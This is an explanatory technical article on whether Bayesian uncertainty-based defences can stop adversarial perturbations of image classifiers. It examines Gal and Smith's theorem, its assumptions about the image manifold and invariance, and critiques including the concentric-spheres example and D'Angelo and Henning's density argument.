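# Data invariance and the image manifold as assumptions behind uncertainty-based defences against adversarial perturbations

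## Adversarial perturbations, uncertainty, the image manifold and invariance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The best-known cases involve photographs. For instance, adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to a picture of a lion can make a neural network that had labelled it correctly label it a library, while a person sees no difference. Researchers have proposed defences since the early 2010s, but others have broken most of them, often soon after publication.

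One family of defences measures how uncertain the model is about each input and withholds the label when the uncertainty is too high, rather than trying to label perturbed images correctly. This can only work if perturbed images are unusual in some way that raises the measured uncertainty, so the case for these defences depends as much on facts about images as about networks.

### Small changes and meaningless images

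"Small" needs a measure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count x′ as an adversarial example for a natural input x if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some distance and ε is the size limit. Two distances dominate work on images:

- the largest change to any single pixel value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| (the max norm);
- the Euclidean length of the whole change, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².

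The largest change to any single number and the Euclidean length of the whole change can rank two perturbations differently. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, gives a largest change of 0.004 but a Euclidean length of about 1.5. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that neither distance matches human perception well. Researchers use them because they are explicit, and assume that a small enough change does not alter the true class.

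That such tiny changes can do damage follows from arithmetic in many dimensions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. For the photograph above, with ε = 1/255 and weights averaging 0.01, the shift is about 5.9. In a logistic classifier that is enough to take a probability from 5% to 95%. Deep networks are not linear, but they are close enough for the same recipe to work. The fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. On MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten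 digits, a change of 0.25 per pixel made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong labels. (A quarter of the whole range sounds like a lot. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people still read the digits easily.)

A different failure often goes by the same name. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random pixels and repeatedly mutated the images, keeping those that raised the network's confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, they produced patterns that resembled no digit but that an MNIST network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. After retraining the network with such patterns as a separate class, they could still produce new ones that fooled it. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of pure random noise to an MNIST network, and it gave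 some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them.

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) uses one definition to cover failures on both meaningless images and perturbed ones. This is reasonable for a theorem, but it is useful to separate the two when judging a defence. A meaningless image has no correct label and lies far from all training data, so a warning signal has a long distance over which to rise. A perturbed photograph of a lion should still be labelled a lion, and it lies very close to a photograph that the model handles well. Success at flagging meaningless images is therefore weak evidence that a defence will flag perturbed ones.

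### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Usually many other settings would fit the same training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps them in play. It begins with a probability distribution over the weights (the prior), updates it on the training data D to get another (the posterior, p(w|D)), and predicts by averaging:

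p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Here y is the label, x the input and w the weights. Each setting of the weights contributes a prediction in proportion to how plausible that setting is given the data. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the averaging matters most when the data leave the weights poorly determined, as is normal for large networks.

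Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network, so in practice one averages the predictions from sampled weight settings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a computationally intensive sampling method that serves as the reference for small networks. Monte Carlo dropout needs much less computation. It switches off random units at test time, as many networks already do during training, and treats each run as a sample. Another option is a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained from different random starts. Wilson and Izmailov regard it as a good approximation to the Bayesian average in its own right.

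The theory relies on a related object, the Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. If this correlation fades with distance, the training data constrain the function tightly near the training points and only weakly far away, so uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Certain very wide Bayesian neural networks converge to Gaussian processes, and the kernel then determines whether their uncertainty grows in this way and how fast.

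### Uncertainty as disagreement

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training examples similar to the input, so adding such examples would help. A defence against adversarial perturbations needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, because a digit can be ambiguous without having been perturbed.

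The usual measure is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

I = H[y|x,D] − E[ H[y|x,w] ]

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question answered "yes" with probability p equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. The left-hand term is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction, and the right-hand term is the average entropy of their individual predictions. The difference is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label.

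Suppose ten sampled networks look at a picture and each outputs the probability that it shows a cat.

- All ten output 0.5. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit. So I = 1 − 1 = 0: the networks agree that the picture is ambiguous.
- Five output 0.99 and five output 0.01. The average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network alone is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. So I = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits.

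The averaged prediction alone does not distinguish these cases. In a third case, which matters to an attacker, all ten output 0.99. Both terms are then 0.08 and I is 0, whether or not the picture shows a cat, because mutual information measures disagreement and does not detect a mistake that all ten share.

The measure has other weaknesses. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that it does not peak under complete ignorance. In the ten-network example, if the outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is one natural way to represent complete ignorance, I is only about 0.28 bits, less than a third of what the two confident camps produced. The measure may also be misleadingly small in larger models. According to *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), Fellaji and Pennerath found in 2024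 that estimated epistemic uncertainty can become small as networks grow, even when training data are scarce. The measure is still the standard choice, and most experiments on these defences use it or a similar one.

### The image manifold

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel's value. Choosing these values at random almost always produces static. Handwritten digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of a loop. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional region of pixel space, called the image manifold. A changed image is on-manifold if it stays within that region and off-manifold if it leaves.

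Two ways of turning an image of a 4 into a 9 illustrate the image manifold. Fading one image into the other pixel by pixel follows a straight line through pixel space. This path leaves the manifold, because the halfway image is two grey digits laid over each other, which nobody would write. Gradually closing the top of the 4 stays on the manifold, because every stage, including an ambiguous one in the middle, is something a person might write in a hurry.

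Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, ran a version of this comparison. For the redrawing, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, and moved between two digits in the compressed space. Mutual information stayed roughly flat along that path and peaked in the middle of the pixel fade. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose on both paths, since the class was unclear on both. The defence needs this behaviour, but Smith and Gal assumed the autoencoder follows the manifold, and blending the pixels of two digits is a much cruder departure from it than an adversarial perturbation. Whether perturbations leave the manifold at all is a separate empirical question.

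"Low-density" and "out-of-distribution" are easily confused with "off-manifold". Data density, p(x), is how probable an input is under the distribution that produced the training data. Off-manifold images have low density, but so do rare images on the manifold. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a printed letter shown to a digit classifier. The letter can still be a natural image, in which case it is on the manifold if the manifold contains all natural images. Smith and Gal at one point equate the image manifold with the training data, which would make the letter off-manifold.

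### Two invariances

Shift a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left and it still shows a cat. A transformation T has label invariance if it leaves the label distribution unchanged:

p(y|T(x)) = p(y|x)

It has density invariance if it leaves the probability of inputs unchanged:

p(T(x)) = p(x)

In their informal description, Gal and Smith require a model to be invariant to everything "the data distribution is invariant to", which could suggest both conditions. Their formal definition contains only the condition on labels.

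Label invariance and density invariance can each hold without the other. A photograph of a cat turned upside down still shows a cat, so label invariance holds. But people rarely take or keep upside-down photographs, and if there is one for every thousand upright ones, the density drops by a factor of about a thousand. Conversely, in a collection of digits where 6s and 9s are equally common and each 9 is an exact half-turn of a 6, a half-turn of any 6 or 9 changes its label but not its density.

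The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that a given set of transformations can produce from it. For the cat under rotation, the orbit is the same photograph at every angle. If each sampled network gives identical outputs along the orbit, both terms of the mutual information are also constant along it. The model is then exactly as certain about the upside-down cat as about the upright one, although the upside-down cat is a thousand times rarer. An exactly invariant model therefore cannot have an uncertainty that follows data density, unless density is constant along each orbit. Accepting the upside-down cat is surely the right behaviour, but being uncertain where density is low is a different requirement from being invariant wherever the labels are, and a model can meet one by failing the other.

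### Rejecting what the model is unsure about

The defence itself is short:

1. Run the input through a number of sampled networks and average their predictions.
2. Compute the mutual information I from the same outputs.
3. If I is above a chosen threshold, withhold the label, or hand the input to a person. Otherwise return the label.

Systems in use already do something like this. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such inputs. Most came from simple cropping, masking or blurring, and none came from computed perturbations.

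Lowering the uncertainty threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the model's coverage, the share of valid inputs it accepts, because a model that rejects everything is never fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues found an early example of this trade-off in a radial basis function network, which is confident only close to certain stored points. The fast gradient sign method fooled it on 55.4% of MNIST images, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images, so a confidence threshold would have separated them easily. However, the network generalised poorly because its units are not invariant to any significant transformation. An ensemble of twelve conventional networks generalised well but gave no such protection. Perturbations aimed at a single member still produced an error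 rate of 87.9% for the whole ensemble.

Gal and Smith prove that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it is invariant in the right way and uncertain in the right places. For a real classifier, the procedure needs all of the following.

- Natural images lie on or near a thin region of pixel space.
- A perturbation that stays within the size limit and changes the label takes the image out of that region.
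- Epistemic uncertainty rises outside the region, and fast enough to pass the threshold within the distance that the size limit allows.
- The model shares the transformations under which labels stay the same. Where it does not, the defence may still stop attacks, but coverage falls.
- The sampled networks represent the posterior well enough that they disagree where they should.
- The conditions on perturbations and uncertainty hold at the worst point within the limit, and not just for typical perturbations. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, searches for exactly those inputs on which the networks are wrong together.

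## The argument that an invariant model with the right uncertainty cannot be fooled

Gal and Smith (2018) gave the first version of the theorem on which these defences rest in *Idealised Bayesian Neural Networks Cannot Have Adversarial Examples*. They later retitled the preprint *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. The later title fits better because the proof uses only two properties of a model, and some non-Bayesian models have them too. The model must be invariant to the transformations that preserve labels (the invariance condition), and it must be uncertain everywhere except close to its training data and their transformed copies (the uncertainty condition).

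### Definitions

The theorem concerns a two-class classifier whose output p(x), the probability it gives to class 1, changes continuously with the input x. The classifier is confident in class 1 if p(x) > 1 − e and in class 0 if p(x) < e, where e is a small threshold. Gal and Smith suggest e = 0.1, so a confident label has a probability above 90%. (They write ε for this threshold, but here ε is already the size limit on a perturbation.)

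They count two kinds of input as adversarial examples:

- an input far from the training data that nevertheless gets a confident label;
- an input made by slightly changing another one, where the model is confident about both but gives them different labels.

Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example differs from that of Carlini and colleagues, which counts every misclassification within the size limit. If a perturbation makes a model label a cat as a dog with probability 0.8, Carlini and colleagues count it but Gal and Smith do not, because a model that answers only above 90% would withhold the label. The theorem can therefore rule out confident errors, but it cannot guarantee that the model labels perturbed images correctly.

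The training set is finite, and no input in it has both labels. Gal and Smith need the second condition because no network can output both 0 and 1 for the same picture. Let 𝒯 be the set of all transformations T for which p(y|T(x)) = p(y|x) at every training input x. They apply every T in 𝒯 to every training input and give each result the label of its original, which produces an enlarged set X*. If 𝒯 contained only shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction, every photograph would contribute 441 images. Rotations by arbitrary angles would contribute infinitely many, and the proof allows this.

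An idealised network outputs exactly 1 on every class-1 member of X* and exactly 0 on every class-0 member. This definition includes the invariance condition, because such a network gives the same output for a training image and all its transformed copies. A Bayesian idealised network is an average over many idealised networks. These networks all give the same outputs on X*, so their average is also exactly 0 or 1 there and the mutual information is zero, but their outputs can differ elsewhere.

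### The proof

1. Take any class-1 member x of X*. The output there is 1, and it changes continuously, so there is some distance δ within which it stays above 1 − e. The points closer to x than δ form a ball on which the model is confident in class 1. Every class-0 member has a similar ball on which the output stays below e. The radius can differ from point to point.
2. Balls of opposite classes never overlap, because an output cannot be both above 0.9 and below 0.1.
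3. Now assume the uncertainty condition: at every point outside all the balls, the mutual information I exceeds H(e), the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability e. For e = 0.1 this is 0.325 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), or 0.469 bits, nearly half of the 1-bit maximum.
4. Consider an input outside the balls. Mutual information is the entropy H(p) of the averaged prediction minus a term that cannot be negative, so H(p) ≥ I > H(e). Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls symmetrically on both sides, so it can exceed H(0.1) only if p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The model is not confident, and the input is not an adversarial example.
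5. Consider an input inside a ball. The model is confident, and its label is that of the ball's centre. Gal and Smith count this label as correct, so this input is not an adversarial example either.

Every point in the space is inside some ball or outside all of them, which completes the proof. Gal and Smith add that the proof extends to more than two classes, and that it can allow ambiguous training images if mutual information replaces total entropy.

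The uncertainty condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof uses disagreement between the networks only to show that their average prediction is not close to 0 or 1. Ten networks with outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 fail the condition because their mutual information is 0.28 bits, below the required 0.469, even though an attacker gains nothing from their average prediction of 0.5.

### Two concentric spheres

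An artificial problem illustrates both conditions. Class 1 consists of all points at distance 1 from the origin in a 500-dimensional space, and class 0 of all points at distance 1.3, with the data spread evenly over each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues introduced the problem in 2018 and found confident errors on the spheres themselves, even in networks that made no errors on huge test sets. Rotating a point changes neither its label nor its density, so the conflict over the upside-down cat does not arise.

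The output of a rotation-invariant model depends only on the radius of the input. The orbit of a point under rotation is its whole sphere, so one training point from each sphere is enough for X* to contain both spheres. The remaining task is to choose a function of the radius that is correct at 1 and 1.3.

Take a Gaussian process as the distribution over such functions, and let its kernel be the squared exponential, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the difference between two radii and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades. Let the prior variance be 1, and let there be no noise. Halfway between the spheres, at radius 1.15, the posterior variance is

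1 − 2k²/(1 + c), with k = exp(−0.15²/2ℓ²) and c = exp(−0.3²/2ℓ²).

For ℓ = 0.1, k is 0.325 and c is 0.011, so the variance is about 0.79. The two training points do little to constrain the model's predictions in the gap between them. For ℓ = 1, k is 0.989 and c is 0.956, so the variance is about 0.0003.

The function becomes a classifier if its value is fixed at +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, and its sign determines the class. Each sampled function then assigns every point to one class with probability 1, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the averaged prediction. It exceeds H(0.1) exactly where the averaged probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With ℓ = 0.1, this happens at all radii from about 1.07 to 1.23, which is more than half of the gap between the spheres, and also well inside the inner sphere and well outside the outer one. With ℓ = 1, the model is uncertain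 only in a band about 0.006 wide around 1.15. It confidently assigns the origin to the inner sphere and stays confident out to a radius of about 3.4, where there are no training points.

Both models are Bayesian and rotation-invariant, use exact inference, and fit the training data perfectly, but only the one with the short length scale behaves as the theorem requires. The data are only limited evidence for choosing between them, since the two labels are about five times as likely under the short length scale as under the long one.

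An attacker who starts from the inner sphere and moves 0.3 in a random direction reaches a radius of only about 1.04, because in 500 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the radius. The short-length-scale model still confidently gives the correct label there. Moving straight outwards increases the radius faster, but the model rejects the input after 0.15, and after 0.3 the point is on the outer sphere and really belongs to the other class.

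Without rotation invariance, the training data cover almost none of either sphere. With 1,000 training points, half on each sphere, a new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.3 away from the nearest training point, over four times the gap between the spheres. A Gaussian process with ℓ = 0.1 that measures distance in the full 500-dimensional space has a correlation of around 10⁻³⁷ over that distance, so its uncertainty about the new point is the same as if it had no data. Larger balls would not help much, because a ball around an inner training point can have a radius of at most 0.3 before it reaches the outer sphere, and 500 balls of that size cover less than one part in 10²⁶⁰ of the inner sphere.

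This extreme result depends on the model having no useful structure. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) trained a logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates, again with 1,000 training points. The decision boundaries of such a model can only be ellipsoids aligned with the axes. The model is invariant to flipping the sign of any coordinate, but not to rotation. They compared several ways of handling uncertainty about its weights and, for each, searched the spheres' surfaces for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class.

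| Method | Average probability of the right class on ordinary sphere points | Probability of the wrong class at the worst point found |
|---|---|---|
| Single most probable setting of the weights | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data (bootstrap) | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian fitted around the most probable setting (Laplace) | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Sampling from the posterior | 0.976 | 0.558 |
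| Sampling, with a prior that favours spheres | 1.000 | 0.341 |

The single best model made fewer than one error in 100,000 on ordinary points but still gave the wrong label a probability close to 1 at the worst point. With posterior sampling, the wrong label at the worst point had a probability of only 0.558, so a 90% threshold would reject it. Coverage also stayed reasonable, because an average probability of 0.976 for the right label on ordinary points implies that at least 76% of them exceeded 0.9. So a Bayesian model without full rotation invariance does not have to reject nearly every input. At the other extreme, the Laplace method avoids confident errors by being uncertain about every input.

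The last row comes closest to Gal and Smith's recipe. Its prior assumes that the 500 weights lie close to a common value, which makes the ellipsoid nearly a sphere, and this improved both columns. But Bekasov and Murray chose that prior because they knew the answer, and they expect the choice of prior to matter even more in deeper networks on realistic problems. Their attack was also a single gradient-based search, and a better search might find worse points. Drawing fresh posterior samples lowered the wrong-class probability at the sampled model's worst point from 0.558 to 0.205, so the attack's success depended partly on the particular samples used. For the bootstrap ensemble, the probability was still 0.957 with fresh samples, which suggests that its error comes from the training method.

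### Other models that could meet the conditions

Gal and Smith use the spheres to compare Bayesian networks with several alternatives. A conventional network that is rotation-invariant has no adversarial examples on the spheres, because one correct output on each sphere means the network is correct at every point on it. But its output can be anything for meaningless inputs off the spheres, such as points with a radius of 2, because training penalises wrong answers only on training points, which all lie on the spheres.

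One might train such a network with a third class that means "don't know". Gal and Smith object that this class would need infinitely many training examples, since even when rotation invariance reduces each point to its radius, every radius except 1 and 1.3 belongs to it. This objection is fairly weak for the spheres, because a few hundred radii on a fine grid would probably be enough. It is much stronger for photographs, because nobody can list all the ways an image may fail to be natural.

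Radial basis function networks, which are confident only close to certain stored points, can satisfy the uncertainty condition without any averaging, provided their output falls to an even split between the classes quickly enough as the input moves away from those points. They would be confident across both spheres if they were also rotation invariant, but otherwise only near the stored points. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that a radial basis network tested on digits had little confidence in its mistakes but generalised poorly.

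A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training point, and it can reject inputs whose closest training point is too far away. It also has no adversarial examples in Gal and Smith's sense, but again its coverage is low unless the distance ignores rotations. Gal and Smith also object to the cut-off distance, because it should be shorter where training data are dense and longer where they are sparse. The Bayesian approach instead sets its threshold on probabilities, which have the same meaning everywhere if the model is well calibrated. This advantage is limited because a Gaussian process with a fixed length scale also has a typical distance built in. With ℓ = 0.1, the model on the spheres accepted only radii within about 0.07 of a training point.

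### Whether such a model exists

Gal and Smith point out that they have not proved that an idealised Bayesian network exists, only that it would have no adversarial examples if it did. No continuous classifier meets the uncertainty condition exactly as they state it. Along a straight line from a class-1 training image to a class-0 one, the output moves continuously from 1 to 0, so the line must leave the class-1 balls somewhere. At the point where it leaves, the output is still at least 0.9, because it was above 0.9 at every point just before. The entropy of the averaged prediction is therefore at most H(0.1), and mutual information cannot exceed that entropy. But the point lies outside the balls, where the condition requires mutual information above H(0.1).

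The condition is easy to repair because the proof only needs the output to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, inclusive, outside the balls. A model whose output depends only on the distance from the input to each class's part of X* can satisfy this. But the repaired condition just means that the model is not confident outside the balls. An adversarial example must by definition get a confident label, so half of the theorem, that there are no adversarial examples outside the balls, is now assumed. The other half, that there are none inside them, follows from the way the balls were drawn.

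The theorem is still useful because it separates two tasks that people often conflate, recognising valid inputs and declining invalid ones, and shows that neither is sufficient alone. The hard part is determining which real models come close to meeting its conditions.

Gal and Smith partly answer the question of whether uncertainty grows away from the data. As a network with one hidden layer and sine activations gets wider, it converges to a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, whose uncertainty does grow away from the data. In his 2016 doctoral thesis, Gal observed the same in deep Bayesian networks with the more common ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. But Gal and Smith concede that uncertainty may grow too slowly, or not at all, depending on the kernel and its settings. In the sphere calculation, for example, changing one number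 from 0.1 to 1 removed nearly all the uncertainty in the gap. They conjecture that how fast uncertainty grows is linked to the greatest rate at which the network's output can change.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) assumes unlimited data instead of invariance. It considers very large networks trained on so many examples that all plausible networks agree everywhere on the data manifold. Off the manifold, the networks still differ. For every network whose error increases in some direction pointing off the manifold, an equally plausible network's error decreases in that direction. These slopes cancel in the average, so an attack that follows the averaged slope has no direction to follow.

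The result does not require a list of symmetries, but it applies in a limit that no real dataset reaches. It also concerns the slope at points on the manifold, and a zero slope at a point does not rule out a confident error a short distance away. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accept the theory but report that even networks sampled with HMC are highly susceptible to simple attacks.

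### How large the balls are

The theorem sets no minimum radius for the balls. If every ball had a radius of 0.003, less than the smallest step between 8-bit pixel values, the ball around an 8-bit photograph would contain no other 8-bit image. A model with such balls could satisfy the theorem while accepting only the training photographs and their transformed copies.

The radius that continuity guarantees depends on how steeply the output can change. If the output changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, each ball has a radius of at least e/L. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by one intensity step moves it a distance of about 1.5. The balls are guaranteed to contain every change of that size only if L is about 0.07 or less, and the output would then need a distance of around 15 to go from 0 to 1. A defence can instead use smaller balls and rely on rejection,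 but it then rejects many images that differ imperceptibly from a training photograph.

The proof also treats the label of a ball's centre as correct for everything in the ball, which can be wrong. In the spheres example, suppose a model without rotation invariance has a ball of radius 0.35 around a training point on the inner sphere, and no training point on the outer sphere is nearby. The ball then includes part of the outer sphere, where the model confidently gives the wrong label. This does not count as an error under the theorem. The problem disappears if X* contains every valid input, because the model's output would then be 0 at every point of the outer sphere and the ball could not reach it. The guarantee of correct labels therefore depends on coverage, even though Gal and Smith treat coverage separately.

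The proof also never uses the size of a perturbation. In the Gaussian process with the short length scale, moving from radius 1.06 to 1.24, a distance of 0.18, changes one confident label into the other. If that counts as a small change, the move satisfies the definition of an adversarial example. One can object that both labels are right because each point is much nearer to the sphere whose label it gets, but this objection relies on a notion of the true label that the definition leaves out, and it works only where the classes are far apart compared with the perturbations.

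### Invariance to everything, or to a chosen group

In the revised paper, 𝒯 contains all transformations that leave the labels of the training inputs unchanged. They need not be geometric, smooth or reversible. For example, a map that sends one training photograph of a cat to another photograph of a cat, and leaves every other image unchanged, belongs to 𝒯 because it preserves labels. There is such a map for every clear photograph of a cat, so X* contains all of them. A single training photograph of a dog brings in every clear photograph of a dog in the same way. An idealised network is correct on all of X*, including all these photographs, so under this reading the invariance condition simply requires the classifier to be correct.

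Adversarial perturbations raise a similar problem. If a perturbation is too small to change what an image shows, adding it is a label-preserving transformation, so a perturbed image of a lion belongs to X*. The idealised network must then confidently label it a lion, and uncertainty plays no part in stopping the attack. The problem does not arise if the perturbed image never occurs in natural data. The conditional p(y|x) is defined as p(x, y)/p(x), which has no value where p(x) = 0, so such an image has no label distribution to preserve. But the theorem then relies on perturbed images having zero density, which is a claim about photographs that needs its own evidence.

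The first version of the paper makes a weaker assumption, that labels stay the same under some set of transformations, and suggests translations and local deformations for images. The theorem still holds, and it no longer assumes that the classifier is correct. However, X* now contains only the orbits of the training inputs. Shifting a photograph of a cat by up to 10 pixels along each axis gives 441 photographs, all of the same cat. The spheres are unusual because the orbits of two points contain all the data. No known group of transformations turns one cat into every other cat without ever turning a cat into a dog. Whether the model accepts a photograph of an unseen cat therefore depends on the balls and on whatever else the network has learned, neither of which the theorem describes in detail.

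### The coverage argument

Carbone and colleagues object that it is unclear how to check the conditions in practice, since this would require verifying that a network is invariant under all the symmetries of the data. Gal and Smith had already acknowledged that these symmetries are very hard to specify for real images. In their view, a missing invariance reduces coverage but not safety, because the model rejects valid images it should have recognised. One can measure coverage without knowing the symmetries.

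Gal and Smith also argue that low test error implies high coverage. Suppose a model f makes no errors on the data distribution and no input is ambiguous. Then f(x) is the true label y for every x outside a set of probability zero. If T preserves labels, the true label of T(x) is also y, so f(T(x)) = y = f(x). The model is therefore invariant to T almost everywhere, even if nobody built in the invariance or identified it. For full coverage, every valid input must also be a transformed copy of some training input. They cite a dropout network's accuracy of over 99% on the MNIST test images as evidence that real models come close.

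The argument infers f(T(x)) = y from T(x) having the label y, which is valid only where the data distribution produces T(x). If T turns cats upside down and the data contain no upside-down cats, a model with no errors on the data can give any output for them. So the argument covers only transformations that turn likely inputs into likely inputs. This requirement is weaker than density invariance, but it is still a condition on density that the definition of 𝒯 does not include.

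High accuracy also doesn't guarantee coverage. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.6 on every image makes no errors, but with a 90% threshold it accepts nothing. Exceptions with a probability of zero, or of one in a billion, make no difference to test error, but an attacker needs only one such point. For example, the model on the spheres made fewer than one error in 100,000 on ordinary points, but gave a wrong answer a probability of 99.9% at the worst point.

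Gal and Smith also measure confidence directly, which is more informative. They report that convolutional networks have low uncertainty on test images from the same source as their training images, on a variety of real tasks. This is good evidence of coverage. They conclude that the main difficulty with practical Bayesian networks is that approximate inference does not raise uncertainty fast enough away from the data, and they call for better inference methods. Smith (2022), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, later asked whether existing network architectures are the best way to get reasonable uncertainty. Better inference would not have helped the Gaussian process with the long length scale, because its inference was already exact.

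Even a perfect detector of this kind would solve only part of the problem. Bekasov and Murray note that a good model should label every valid input confidently and correctly, rather than only detect the adversarial ones. There is also little reason to expect detection to be much easier than robust classification. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Tramèr that shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier, though a computationally inefficient one. They conclude that claims to detect adversarial examples reliably deserve as much scrutiny as claims to classify them correctly.

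## The argument that uncertainty need not follow data density

Gal and Smith's theorem assumes a model that becomes uncertain wherever it lacks training data. But epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which label function is correct, and limited data can be enough to determine that function even where there are no training examples. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even exact Bayesian inference gives no general reason to expect high uncertainty where data are scarce. If they are right, the better inference methods that Gal and Smith call for would not be enough to guarantee the uncertainty their theorem requires.

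### Two hypotheses that differ everywhere

The simplest example is a model that allows only two label functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a bounded region. Once the data rule out h, only g remains, so there is no disagreement about the label of any input, inside or outside the region.

Suppose g gives every picture a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 of showing a cat, h gives the other of these two values, and both start equally plausible. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits for every picture. After ten labelled photographs, nine of which have the label that g favours, the odds are 9⁸ to 1 in favour of g, or about 43 million to 1. The mutual information is then practically zero for every picture, including pure static.

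D'Angelo and Henning accept that neural networks can represent vastly more than two functions, but point out that this flexibility allows the plausible functions to disagree away from the data without guaranteeing that they will. Whether they do depends on the prior over functions, which the architecture and the prior over weights determine together. In one experiment, they fitted the same network to the same one-dimensional data with two different priors over its weights. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty differed greatly away from the training points.

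### When uncertainty does follow density

A Gaussian process shows what the link requires. For training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and label noise with variance s², its posterior variance at a new input x is

v(x) = k(x,x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x,xᵢ), with βᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ k(x,xⱼ).

Here M is the inverse of K + s²I, where K contains the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs. The first term is the uncertainty without any data, and the sum is the amount by which the training data reduce it.

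With a squared-exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the first term is 1 everywhere. If the training points are many length scales apart, K is close to the identity matrix and M is close to I/(1 + s²). The variance then becomes

v(x) ≈ 1 − (1/(1 + s²)) Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/ℓ²),

where dᵢ is the distance from x to xᵢ. The sum puts a bell-shaped bump on every training point. Apart from a constant factor, this is kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate p(x) from a sample. D'Angelo and Henning accordingly describe the epistemic uncertainty of such a model as roughly "const − p(x)".

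The approximation fails when training points crowd together. With s² = 0.02, the variance at a location with one training example is about 0.02, and with a hundred examples at the same location it is 0.0002. A hundredfold difference in density has almost no effect on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance mainly reflects whether there are data nearby, and hardly reflects how many. (D'Angelo and Henning also state that the weights βᵢ are never negative, which is wrong. With training points at 0 and 1, ℓ = 1 and the same noise, the weight of the point at 0 is −0.34 for a new input at 2.)

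More data do not necessarily strengthen the link between uncertainty and data density. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel are so smooth that their exact values throughout any interval determine them everywhere. If the length scale stays fixed while data fill the interval, uncertainty eventually disappears outside the interval too. D'Angelo and Henning avoid this by letting the length scale shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

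### Wide ReLU networks

The kernels of wide ReLU networks lack both properties that the derivation used. Their prior variance is not constant, and their correlations do not depend on distance alone. This is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, whose kernel is proportional to

|x| |x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

Setting x′ = x shows that the prior variance grows with the squared length of the input, so doubling every pixel value quadruples it. Dividing out the lengths gives the correlation, which depends only on the angle between the inputs. Multiplying every pixel value by ten doesn't change an image's direction, so the original and the scaled copy have a correlation of exactly 1, however far apart they are. A noiseless label for the original then removes all uncertainty about the copy. If pixel values run from 0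 to 1, no two images are more than 90 degrees apart, so the correlation never falls below 0.32, its value at 90 degrees.

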